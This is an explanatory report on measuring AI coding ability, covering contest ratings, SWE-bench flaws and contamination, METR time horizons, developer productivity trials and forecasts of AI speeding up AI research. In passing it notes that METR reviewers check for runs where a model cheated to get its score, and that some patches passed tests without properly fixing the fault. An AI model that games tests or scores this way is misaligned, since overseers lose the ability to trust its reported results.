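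The zero was less informative than it sounds, because a person with the same rating of 2116 would have less than a 1 per cent chance of solving a problem rated 3000. The breakdown by type of problem was more informative, because the models' performance varied much more between types than people's did. The models did well on problems that needed a known technique or a long, systematic derivation, and badly on those that depended on a key observation.

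One problem that depends on an observation is a game on a row of red and blue cells. On her turn, Alice picks two neighbouring cells, at least one of them red, and paints both white. Bob does the same with blue, and whoever cannot move loses. The player whose colour has more cells at the start wins. If the numbers are equal, the winner depends only on the lengths of the stretches of alternating colours, and beyond a certain length their effect repeats every 34 cells. Someone who notices all this can write the program in under twenty lines.

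Zheng and colleagues compared 125 failed submissions by o3-mini with 125 by people of similar rating. The model made 34 more errors in the logic of its algorithms than the people did, but 25 fewer in turning an algorithm into code. They concluded that good results came largely from precise implementation and tools rather than superior reasoning.

That was a reasonable description of the models of early 2025. Codesota lists later ratings on the same benchmark of 2176 for GPT-5, 2439 for Gemini 3 Pro and 2887 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. In the test by Lin and colleagues, 26 problems had an estimated difficulty of 3400 or more. Their system failed only four problems in the whole test, so it solved at least 22 of those 26. The problems had been public for months, so contamination is possible, and the system used far more computation than a single attempt.

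The 2026 AtCoder final avoids the first objection because its problems were new, and it also directly tested the old weakness. Dębiak described the problems as extremely heavy on thinking and relatively easy to implement. Two were unusually hard even by AtCoder's standards. OpenAI's system solved the first of these after about three hours and several failed attempts, so it could still find the ideas, at least with that much time.

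AI solvers can be much less reliable in ordinary use. *How Prompt Style Affects AI Accuracy and Speed in Competitive Programming* (2026) tested an AI solver on three IOI tasks, with one submission each and no feedback. Its average score ranged from 25 to 67 out of 100 across the tasks, while the average contestant scored between 37 and 38 on each. The solver beat the average contestant on only one task, so a comparison based on one or two tasks could have made it look far better or worse than it was.

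### What a contest task contains

An AtCoder task that *LiveCodeBench Pro* uses as an example gives two strings of 0s and 1s and asks how few digits must change for the shorter string to appear inside the longer one. With 0001 and 101, the answer is one. The contestant receives:

- a complete specification, including the largest possible input (a million digits for each string)
- limits of three seconds and 1,024 megabytes of memory
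- a judge with hidden tests.

The obvious method, comparing the shorter string with every position in the longer one, can take 250 billion comparisons. The fast Fourier transform, a standard technique, counts all the mismatches together and is fast enough. The finished program is short and has to do only this one job.

The hidden tests are more thorough than the testing most software gets before release. On Codeforces, expert testers write plausible wrong programs to make sure that the tests reject them. During a round, contestants can also submit inputs meant to break each other's programs, and the site adds the successful ones to the tests.

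A contest task leaves out most of what makes software engineering difficult, such as vague requests, existing code, review by colleagues and maintenance. Contestants also don't have to keep the program secure, decide how much risk is acceptable or work with databases and services that other people control.

OpenAI's own figures give some idea of how contest gains carry over to larger tasks. The company tested its models on HackerRank Astra, a set of 65 programming projects that can involve several files. From GPT-4o to o1-preview, the Codeforces rating rose by 450 points and the share of Astra projects completed at the first attempt rose by about 10 percentage points. From o1-preview to o1, the rating rose by another 415 points, but the Astra share rose by only 3 percentage points. Two steps are too few to establish a pattern, but a forecast based on the first would have predicted about three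 times the actual Astra improvement in the second.

### Contests and research in algorithms

Algorithmic contests are closer to algorithms research than to software work, because contests and research both depend mainly on finding a method and understanding why it works. The best evidence comes from Lin and colleagues, who originally built their harness to prove theorems. To use it on Codeforces, they added only a final step of writing the program and the ability to run it. On one problem, the harness divided the work into five parts, the first four on the mathematics and the algorithm and the last on writing the code.

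The same harness contributed to new results in theoretical computer science. One concerns choosing a small sample of rows from a large table so that calculations on the sample stay close to those on the whole table. For a family of problems with a parameter p above 2, the known guarantee required a number of rows that grew as 1/εᵖ, where ε is the permitted error. The new proof reduced this to 1/ε². With p = 4 and an error of 10 per cent, that factor falls from 10,000 to 100.

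The advance, however, was a better proof that the existing method of choosing the rows needed fewer of them, so there was no new program for a contest judge to test. The harness also produced lower bounds, which prove that no method of a certain kind can do better than some limit, and a contest judge can't test those either.

Contestants can also succeed without understanding why their method works. They can guess a pattern and let the judge check it, whereas a researcher would still have to prove it. Zheng and colleagues found that extra attempts helped models most on several kinds of problem where this sort of guessing is possible.

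One system's scores show the difference. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, the harness solved 98 per cent of the Codeforces problems but only 54 per cent of the 300 tasks in TCS-Bench, which requires proofs of theorems from leading conferences in theoretical computer science. An automated grader marked the proofs. Even in TCS-Bench, the system was given the theorems and only had to prove them.

Heuristic contests, with problems such as planning deliveries, are closer to applied research on algorithms. Between the two AtCoder finals, an agent from the Japanese company Sakana AI won a four-hour heuristic contest against 804 people. The company says the agent found a new algorithm that did better than the one the organisers had in mind. A research team could use such an agent on any problem where a program can score the solutions, but someone would first have to decide what counts as a good solution.

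## How coding forecasts moved from contest ratings to repository tasks

A contest programmer starts with an empty file, but most software work means changing code that already exists. From late 2023, forecasters of AI's progress in programming therefore gave more attention to repository tasks, which are requests to change an existing code base, usually scored by running the project's tests. They later turned to the length of task that AI could complete, and in 2026 to how much AI was speeding up research at the companies that build it. These measures came closer to what forecasters wanted to know, but keeping the tests fair and agreeing on the results were harder.

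### Questions about short programs

APPS, a benchmark from May 2021, consists of problems from programming-contest and practice websites. The forecasting site Metaculus used APPS for one of the four conditions in its question about when the first general AI system would appear. The system had to solve at least 90 per cent of the interview-level problems with its first answer.

Such a condition is easy to check because the problems and tests are fixed. Codesota's *SWE-bench* now lists APPS as saturated, meaning that the best models score too close to the maximum for the benchmark to separate them. Saturation alone could not settle the Metaculus question, which also requires robotic skill, among other things. A high APPS score shows that a model can write short programs to a complete specification, so forecasters who cared about software engineering needed another measure.

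### One SWE-bench task

Researchers at Princeton released SWE-bench in October 2023. It has 2,294 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. Each task comes from an issue on the code-sharing site GitHub, where users report faults and ask for improvements, together with the change that resolved it. One task comes from Django, a toolkit for building websites:

1. **The issue.** A user complains that Django's login function "shouldn't make a database query when username is None". If someone tries to log in without a username, Django searches its database for a user who can't be there.
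2. **The code.** The model receives the text of the issue and the whole Django code base as it stood before the fix. It has to find the right function itself.
3. **The patch.** The model edits the code. Django's own programmers had added two lines, which make the function stop at once if the username or password is missing.
4. **Tests that must change from failing to passing.** These detect the original fault. For this issue, such a test can attempt a login without a username and count the database queries.
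5. **Tests that must keep passing.** These catch a patch that breaks something else. Some websites identify users by email address, for example, and the function looks for that address just before it searches the database. Putting the two new lines above this step would stop the needless query but lock those users out.

The tests are hidden from the model, and a task counts as resolved only if every test passes. According to Codesota, Anthropic's Claude 2 resolved 1.96 per cent of the tasks, or about 45, when the benchmark launched.

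SWE-bench was more relevant to software work than contests were, but its tests were less suitable for scoring. Contest organisers write tests to judge any program someone might submit, while Django's programmers wrote theirs to check one particular fix. The tasks also weren't new, since the issues and their solutions had been public on GitHub for years.

### SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) explains that the company used repository tasks to track how far its models could act without supervision. Faulty tasks made the models look less capable than they were. Some tests rejected correct patches, some issues were too vague to have one right solution, and some tests failed for reasons unrelated to the patch, such as the Python version. OpenAI had three software engineers review each of 1,699 tasks, about 5,000 reviews in total. It kept 500 tasks, which gave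 forecasters a more accurate measure.

SWE-bench Verified, as OpenAI called the smaller set, soon appeared in forecasts. The scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025 when the best score was about 64 per cent, included a projected trend in its scores. In the comments on tdo's *tdko's Shortform* (2025), Aaron Staley pointed out that the trend required 85 per cent by the end of August, while the best model had reached 75. The first score above 85 per cent listed by Codesota is Claude Opus 4.7's 87.6 in April 2026, roughly eight months after the trend's date.

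By then OpenAI had stopped reporting the benchmark. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), published that February, gives two reasons, and the first is that many of the remaining failures were the tests' fault. OpenAI had at least six engineers examine each of 138 tasks that its o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in 59.4 per cent of them:

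- In 35.5 per cent, the tests demanded details that a correct solution didn't need. One set of tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name the issue never mentions, so a model that chose any other name failed.
- In 18.8 per cent, the tests checked for things nobody had asked for. For one task, the original programmers had fixed three faults together, but the model received a description of only one.
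- The other 5.1 per cent had various other faults.

About 82 tasks, or 16 per cent of the benchmark, are faulty. A model that solved every sound task and none of the faulty ones would score just under 84 per cent, slightly less than the *AI 2027* trend required.

OpenAI's second reason was contamination. Models could pass some of the faulty tasks if their training data included the answer. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them had tests for a new setting called `edit_only`, which the issue did not require. GPT-5.2's reasoning mentioned that Django had introduced a setting with that name around version 4.1.

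OpenAI then used GPT-5 to test whether three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, had memorized the tasks. All three could reproduce details of some tasks or their solutions. Given a fragment of the Django issue about usernames, GPT-5.2 reproduced the two lines that the fix added. OpenAI calls this the exact patch, but the model put the lines above the search for an email address, where they would break some logins. Such memorization gives a model a large advantage but doesn't guarantee that it passes.

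Anthropic's best model was slightly ahead of OpenAI's on SWE-bench Verified at the time, so OpenAI had little to lose by dropping the benchmark. However, OpenAI's evidence counts against its own model as much as against its competitors'. Epoch AI has since labelled the benchmark "Flawed" on its page *SWE-bench Verified*.

### SWE-bench Pro and FrontierSWE

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. Scale AI released it in September 2025 with 1,865 tasks from 41 actively maintained projects. To limit contamination, Scale AI took some tasks from commercial code and kept others unpublished. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 scored about 23 per cent at launch, compared with over 70 per cent on SWE-bench Verified.

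Codesota calls this gap a "contamination tax", but the tasks in SWE-bench Pro are also different, so comparing the two scores can't separate the effect of contamination from that of difficulty. OpenAI's check found less contamination in SWE-bench Pro. Some models had memorized parts of tasks, but none reproduced a complete patch. However, outsiders can't inspect the private tasks for faulty tests like those OpenAI found in SWE-bench Verified.

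FrontierSWE tests models on whole projects instead of small fixes. Epoch AI's *FrontierSWE (v2)* describes the September 2026 version, which has 34 tasks in implementation, performance engineering, scientific computing, visual reasoning and AI research. In one task, the model must rewrite the version-control program git in the programming language Zig. In others, it must decode speech from recordings of brain activity or train a weather-forecasting model.

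A model attempts each task five times, with up to 20 hours per attempt. Each attempt is scored from 0 to 100 per cent, with credit for partial success, and the headline figure is the average. A full test can therefore take 3,400 hours (34 tasks × 5 attempts × 20 hours), or more than four months if the attempts are run one after another. Even then, each task accounts for almost 3 per cent of the score, so a model that happens to suit two or three of them can gain several points.

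### How METR measures a time horizon

A percentage on any of these benchmarks is hard to turn into a forecast, because nobody knows what score would mean that AI can replace an engineer. In March 2025 METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, proposed a unit that people already understand. A model's 50 per cent time horizon is the length of task, in skilled human time, that it completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method used until the autumn of 2026:

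1. METR collects self-contained tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity that a program can score.
2. It pays professionals with about five years' experience to do them as fast as they can. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person takes an hour and another takes four, it counts as a two-hour task. For some tasks without reliable times, METR uses an expert's estimate.
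3. The model attempts each task six times. Reviewers look for runs in which it got the score by cheating.
4. METR fits a logistic curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the logarithm of the human time. The horizon is the point at which the curve crosses 50 per cent.

For a task of length t and a model with horizon h, the curve gives odds of success of (h/t)ᵇ, where b measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If h is two hours and b is 1, the odds are 2:1 (67 per cent) on a one-hour task and 1:2 (33 per cent) on a four-hour task. They reach 4:1 (80 per cent) only when the task is as short as half an hour. GPT-5's actual horizons were 2 hours 17 minutes at 50 per cent and 25 minutes at 80 per cent.

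The 50 per cent success rate is an average over tasks. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The horizon measures how long tasks take people, not how long a model can work, and models are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The people METR timed were new to each project. METR compares them to a new hire or freelance contractor, and an engineer who knew the code would often need less time.

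The trend in time horizons is more reliable than any single value. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the results while allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version. But accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47 per cent, and a systematic error in the human times could plausibly raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3.

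However, equal steps on METR's scale may not be equally difficult. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems to check how difficulty for AI rises with the time a task takes humans. Difficulty hardly rises between two and 30 minutes. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Extrapolations from the earlier years rely partly on progress through this easier range.

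### Forecasts of the time horizon

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, possibly faster since 2024. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) extrapolated this trend. The horizon soon became the most popular basis for forecasts about coding. The AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, called it "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs", according to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*.

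Two other forecasters later compared their expectations with the results: Ryan Greenblatt in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), and Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026).

| Forecast | Expected | Result |
|---|---|---|
| METR, March 2025 | A wide range of week-long tasks in two to four years, if the trend held | Horizon of about a work week after 20 months |
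| Greenblatt, early 2025 | Eight hours by August 2025 was a serious possibility | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Cotra, January 2026 | 24 hours by the end of 2026, with 15 and 40 hours as her 20th and 80th percentiles | About 12 hours by early March, about a work week by November |

The November figure comes from *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which cites The Information's report that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models had reached that task length. That figure implies much faster growth than METR first measured. Going from o3's horizon of about 110 minutes to a 40-hour week requires about 4.4 doublings, or 31 months at the original rate, but OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra only about 17 months after o3.

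Greenblatt's forecast was too high and Cotra's was too low, though they made them less than a year apart and both knew the field well. Cotra started from the long-run trend, which implied somewhat less than 20 hours, and raised the estimate slightly in case growth had sped up.

Her forecast was also hard to check against METR's measurements. The estimate of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 had a 95 per cent interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks long enough to challenge the model. In May 2026 METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable, so they could not reliably test most of the range Cotra had considered likely. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented new METR results in November, but Cotra's January forecast was about the old tasks.

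The new tasks include some that are much longer and some that require judgement. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, although they rated the newest models "borderline above the bar" at designing them, up from "clearly below" a year earlier.

Success on long METR tasks does not imply success on equally long tasks at work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolations of METR's results with data that OpenAI and Google had published about their own staff's use of AI. At 80 per cent success, the extrapolated time horizon was 33 times as long as the one from OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as the one from Google's. The comparison uses extrapolations rather than METR's direct measurements, but differences that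 large are hard to attribute to method alone.

### From task length to research speed

The AI Futures Project mainly wanted to know when AI would automate coding and then AI research. Its Automated Coder milestone is an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In December 2025, the group's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than its earlier model had. By April 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo had moved his median date for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

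Both dates depended on converting a time horizon into a milestone. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) described two weaknesses of this method. Nobody knew which horizon corresponded to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite horizon did, and people disagreed strongly about whether the horizon's doubling time would shrink.

Their preferred replacement was coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at the leading companies. They estimate how quickly uplift minus one doubles, since an uplift of one means AI makes no difference. An uplift of 1.5 would become 2 after one doubling, then 3, then 5. Uplift is much closer to the question of when AI will automate coding, but unlike a test score, it depends on an estimate of how fast the engineers would have worked without AI.

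Companies often ask their staff how much they gain from using AI. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed one such survey, published in an Anthropic risk report, and found that it provided little evidence because of its small sample, its framing and people's poor record at judging their own gains.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) compared participants randomly assigned to use either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Each participant had eight hours of working time to make a program for training language models run faster. The Fable 5 group reached the Opus 4.6 group's final result in about 4.4 hours, which is 1.8 times as fast. But this pilot used only one task, and it had no group without AI, so it measures the improvement between two models rather than the total uplift from AI.

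### The forecast of November 2026

Evidence from inside Anthropic moved forecasts most. Between August and October 2026, METR spent 11 weeks studying the company's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found Anthropic was improving its models at roughly twice its previous pace, and tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI.

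Five days later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, converted this into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. On a logarithmic scale, 80 per cent of a doubling is 2⁰·⁸, or about 1.74. In their August models, the chance that AI would be speeding up progress at least 1.7-fold by November was less than 4 per cent, even in Kokotajlo's, the most aggressive.

The group then brought forward its forecast for the Superhuman AI Researcher, roughly the point when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. In August, Kokotajlo, whose forecast was the earliest in the group, had given it a 50 per cent chance of arriving before 2029. In November, everyone who wrote the update thought it would probably arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slowed down. They also gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI would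 outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

They checked the date with several simpler methods. Extrapolating the recent improvement in AI's research judgement gave July or September 2027, while extrapolating employees' reports of uplift gave mid-2028. These methods share much of their evidence, so their agreement is less reassuring than agreement between independent methods.

The METR figure is uncertain. The acceleration ranged from 1.1-fold to 2.9-fold depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and it fell to 1.4-fold when METR included other companies' models. If AI accounted for 80 per cent of a 1.4-fold acceleration, its contribution would be only about 1.3-fold. Much of the evidence also came from tasks with clear answers. The newest kind of forecast therefore still depends partly on benchmark scores, which have the weaknesses described above.

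Outsiders can't check much of the rest. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the evidence could help competitors. The answer to a question about SWE-bench is public, though it may be misleading.

Readers of the same report also disagreed about whether Anthropic had reached "dramatic acceleration", which its safety policy defines as progress at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much, with AI plausibly the cause. The company told investors that it "may imminently meet" this definition. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) thought it already had, based on her reading of METR's report.

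Such evidence is more useful if forecasters decide beforehand what it would mean, as Christiano did for the olympiad. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, from the spring of 2026, did this for uplift. Its author thought a fourfold speed-up of employees' work very unlikely, but said that if he believed in one, his median for the Automated Coder would move from four years away to about 1.3 years. He also estimated that such a speed-up would make AI progress 1.75 times as fast, because research depends on computing power as well as labour. METR's later result is close to that figure, so by his own reasoning his forecast should change substantially.

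### What contest ratings had already shown

Contest ratings gave an early sign that progress was speeding up. The early version of o3 that OpenAI rated in February 2025 scored more than 1,900 points higher on Codeforces than GPT-4o. When METR published its first time horizons a month later, it was still unsure whether growth had accelerated. Epoch AI later found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures, including METR's horizon and an index of mathematics benchmarks, and linked the acceleration to the arrival of reasoning models. For detecting acceleration, contests and mathematics tests gave much the same signal as the software tasks and cost far less.

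Contest ratings were a poor guide to how much software work AI could do. Early o3 was already close to the best human contestants, but o3's time horizon was under two hours. After OpenAI's perfect result at the ICPC World Finals in September 2025, contests could measure little further progress, while the time horizon rose about 17-fold over roughly the next year. In the six months to November 2026, the AI Futures Project's estimate of AI's effect on research speed rose from 1.2 to 1.7, and contest scores could not have shown when that would happen.

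Contests kept one clear advantage because people could agree on the results. In January 2026 Cotra also gave AI about an 80 per cent chance of solving the hardest problem at that year's olympiad, and about a 20 per cent chance of writing a publishable paper for a top mathematics or theoretical computer science venue from scratch. In her August review on Planned Obsolescence (2026), she counts the first as decisively achieved. She had thought AI had achieved the second too, until several people objected that it could prove the theorems but couldn't explain them well enough to write the paper.

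## Whether passing repository tests amounts to software engineering

A SWE-bench score counts the patches that pass a project's tests. The people who run and use software want more from a change than that. There are three standards it could meet:

- It passes the tests.
- A maintainer, one of the people who decide what goes into the project, would accept it.
- It saves people time, after subtracting the time they spend instructing the AI, reading its work and fixing its mistakes.

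Evidence on both steps suggests that meeting one standard does not guarantee meeting the next, so forecasters cannot infer from a test score alone how much software work AI could take over.

### What maintainers thought of patches that passed

In March 2026 METR published a comparison of test results with maintainers' decisions. It recruited four active maintainers from scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest, three of the 12 projects in SWE-bench Verified. The maintainers reviewed 296 patches for 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. The patches came from GPT-5 and four Claude models, the oldest from mid-2024 and the newest from late 2025. Maintainers worked on GitHub as they normally would, without being told whether a person or an AI had written a patch. They either accepted each patch or requested changes and gave their main reason.

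Such decisions are partly a matter of taste. To find out how much, METR mixed in 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68 per cent. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model whose patches were accepted for 34 per cent of tasks scored 50 per cent.

Even after this correction, maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI patches that passed the tests. On average, the models' acceptance scores were 24 percentage points below their test scores, compared with 35 points without the correction. Some features of the study could have biased the result. Maintainers may have recognised human patches that were already in their projects, which would make the AI patches look worse by comparison. But METR told them not to insist that a patch include new tests, which favoured the AI.

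Some of the rejected patches were verbose or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke other code, or passed the tests without properly fixing the reported fault. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4, the acceptance rate hardly improved, but many more patches passed the tests and failed only on code quality. A forecaster relying on test scores would therefore have overestimated the growth in patches that maintainers could merge.

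The tests seldom rejected acceptable patches. Maintainers reviewed failed patches for 27 tasks and would have accepted a patch for only one of them. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified found many tests that rejected correct solutions, but the audit focused on tasks that a model often failed, and METR did not choose its 27 tasks at random.

METR cautions that the study doesn't establish a limit on what the models could do. Each model had one attempt, whereas a human contributor would read the maintainer's comments and revise. Better instructions might also have prevented many of the complaints about style. The result is good evidence that test scores overstated the value of first drafts by models from 2024 and 2025. It provides little evidence about models from late 2026, which METR did not test.

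### Accepted changes that took longer to make

An AI that writes some acceptable patches can still waste a developer's time. Suppose a job takes an hour by hand, and instructing the AI and reading its patch takes 20 minutes. If half the patches are useless and the developer then does those jobs by hand, the average job takes 20 + 30 = 50 minutes, saving ten minutes. If instructing and reading take 35 minutes instead, the average is 65 minutes, so using the AI adds five minutes per job.

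Early experiments found large savings, but on tasks much like those in a contest. In one, developers had to write a basic web server that passed a set of automatic tests, and AI made them 56 per cent faster. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, ran a randomised trial for METR on real work instead:

1. Sixteen experienced developers listed jobs they wanted to do on their own open-source projects, 246 in all. They had worked on these projects for five years on average, and the projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code.
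2. For each job, they predicted how long it would take with and without AI.
3. The equivalent of a coin flip decided whether they could use AI for it. When they could, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.
4. They submitted the finished work to the project's usual review and reported their total time, including revisions.

AI made the jobs take 19 per cent longer, with a 95 per cent interval from 2 to 39 per cent. The developers had predicted that it would cut their time by 24 per cent, and afterwards they still believed the cut had been 20 per cent. Experts in economics and machine learning had predicted a cut of nearly 40 per cent.

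Nearly all the work went through normal review, with or without AI, so developers using AI were producing acceptable changes but taking longer to make them. According to METR, the best models could already complete 40 to 52 per cent of SWE-bench Verified tasks on their own.

The trial was small, and its participants knew their code unusually well, so AI had less to add. Fewer than half had used Cursor before. *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026) describes a trial with 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and another large company, in which AI raised productivity by 26 per cent on average. Junior developers got most of the benefit, and senior developers who knew their code base got little or none.

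### Developers who would not work without AI

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports that the ten developers who returned from the first trial took 18 per cent less time with AI (confidence interval from 38 per cent less to 9 per cent more). The 47 new developers took 4 per cent less (from 15 per cent less to 9 per cent more).

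These figures are probably too low, because developers kept the best uses of AI out of the trial. Some refused to take part because they would have had to do half their work without AI. Of those who did take part, 30 to 50 per cent said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, so developers gave up less money by refusing.

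For example, a developer might have ten tasks that each take two hours by hand. If AI halves the time for four of them and makes no difference to the other six, it saves four hours out of 20, or 20 per cent. But if the developer submits only those six tasks to the trial, the trial will find no saving.

Becker and colleagues think AI was probably speeding developers up by early 2026, but call their data very weak evidence of how much. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, an outside reanalysis, estimated a 20 per cent speed-up using assumptions deliberately chosen to give a high estimate. The refusals are some evidence that AI had become more useful, although developers in the first trial were also sure that AI was helping them when it was slowing them down.

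METR's pilot of November 2026 avoided the problem by comparing two AI models on one fixed task.

Surveys can be run without asking anyone to give up AI, but they rely on the same unreliable self-assessments. METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers in the spring how AI had changed the speed and value of their work. The median respondent reported working three times as fast, but the median reported gain in value was 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question. The two can differ because people use AI for tasks they would otherwise have skipped, such as building an interactive dashboard that would have taken days and isn't very important. Seven people claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. METR could inspect public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain.

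### The share of code that AI writes

AI companies more often publish the share of their code that AI writes. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives the most detail. The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI* reports Google's figure, up from 25 per cent in October 2024. The Microsoft figure comes from the review *Vibe Coding* (2026), and the last row comes from the analytics company DX.

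| Organisation | Date | AI's share | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | May 2026 | Over 80% | Merged lines that company records attribute to Claude |
| Google | 2026 | 75% | New code that AI generated and engineers approved |
| Microsoft | April 2025 | 20–30% | Code in some projects |
| More than 500 organisations | Early 2026 | About 30% | Developers' own estimates for merged code |

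Estimates of how much code AI writes depend on which code is counted. Anthropic's leaders have put Claude's share at 90 per cent or more by including scripts and experimental code. When its chief executive first said 90 per cent, Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* estimated that this was true of merged code only on a minority of teams, and that the company average was closer to 50 per cent. Individuals can be well above the average. Fortune (2026) reported in January that Boris Cherny of Anthropic and an OpenAI researcher known as Roon no longer wrote any code by hand.

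None of these shares measures productivity. An engineer who used to write 100 lines a day could reach a share of 80 per cent by handing 80 of them to AI, with no change in output, or by still writing 100 and having AI add 400.

Output per person is a little more informative. Anthropic says its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and adds that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Thomas Kwa of METR tried to work out by how much. Kwa (2026) starts from a standard economic formula, in which a researcher's output is

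(amount of code)^β × (amount of other work)^(1−β),

where β is the share of time that went on coding before AI. With β at one half and no change in the other work, eight times the code gives √8, or about 2.8 times the output.

This figure would be lower if AI made code wordier. In METR's first trial, developers wrote very roughly 1.8 times as many lines for a task when they could use AI. If the same holds at Anthropic, the true increase in code is about 4.4-fold and the gain in output is about twofold. Researchers may also be writing code of little value, or writing it because it has become fun. Kwa's central guess is a gain of about 2.5 times, and he notes that some of his colleagues disagree.

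The formula also assumes that extra code is useful even if nothing else speeds up. If coding and the other work had to stay in fixed proportion, even instant coding could at most double output. Kwa rejects this possibility because researchers would then have had no reason to produce eight times as much code. That argument is good only if researchers need most of the code they write.

Data from ordinary companies suggest that much of the extra code doesn't become extra software. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) studied 718 firms up to March 2026, comparing those that adopted AI tools early with those that adopted them later or not at all. Coding agents increased the lines of code written by 30 per cent. The number of completed tasks and projects rose slightly, but the increase was not statistically significant, and Chen and Stratton could rule out one of more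 than 12 per cent. Kwa's formula with β at one half would have predicted 14 per cent, so it may slightly overestimate the gain for these firms, unless their engineers spent less than half their time coding.

Chen and Stratton trace the shortfall to code review. After firms adopted agents, reviews took longer, reviewers wrote more comments, and more changes needed revision. *Vibe Coding* cites similar data on 22,000 developers, in which review time, bugs per developer and incidents per change all grew several times faster than individual output.

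Anthropic also says that human review has become a bottleneck, and it now has Claude check every proposed change. Such measures may be working, since Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop AI research at Anthropic from accelerating further over the next year.

### The work that tests leave out

In July 2025 a study led by MIT researchers listed what AI still lacked as a software engineer. Its lead author, Alex Gu, told Brodsky in *AI can write code, but can it beat software engineers?* that models struggled to plan long projects, to understand how a large code base fits together and to infer what users want. For example, a company's website needs to be more robust than a hobby site, even if the user doesn't say so. Benchmarks rarely included maintenance or testing.

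Models have improved at handling unclear requests. In Anthropic staff's sessions with Claude, the success rate on the most open-ended problems reached 76 per cent in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. Another Claude model judged success, so the exact rate is less reliable than the upward trend. Anthropic also studied 129 sessions in which a researcher had taken a wrong turn. Its best model suggested a better next step than the researcher's 64 per cent of the time, compared with 51 per cent for the best model five months earlier. But in 127 sessions where the researcher had chosen well, the models did better only about 20 per cent of the time. Anthropic's staff still mostly decide what to build.

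Large, unfamiliar systems are less of an obstacle for AI than they were. When a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs at Anthropic, an engineer gave Claude access to the system and very little explanation. Claude found the obscure setting responsible and confirmed a fix in about two hours. The same work would normally have taken a person two or three days.

AI is also well suited to some maintenance. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years, mostly because solving other people's bugs is slow. But companies choose which successes to publish, and the growth in bugs and incidents elsewhere shows that AI also creates maintenance work.

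Responsibility for failures has changed least. Someone has to decide whether a change is safe enough to release, undo it if it breaks something and answer to anyone it harms. Anthropic estimates that its automated reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website, so even a company that relies heavily on AI review can't leave release decisions to it. At Google, engineers still approve AI-generated code. As AI writes more of it, they become responsible for more code that they didn't write and may not fully understand.

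### Proofs and patches

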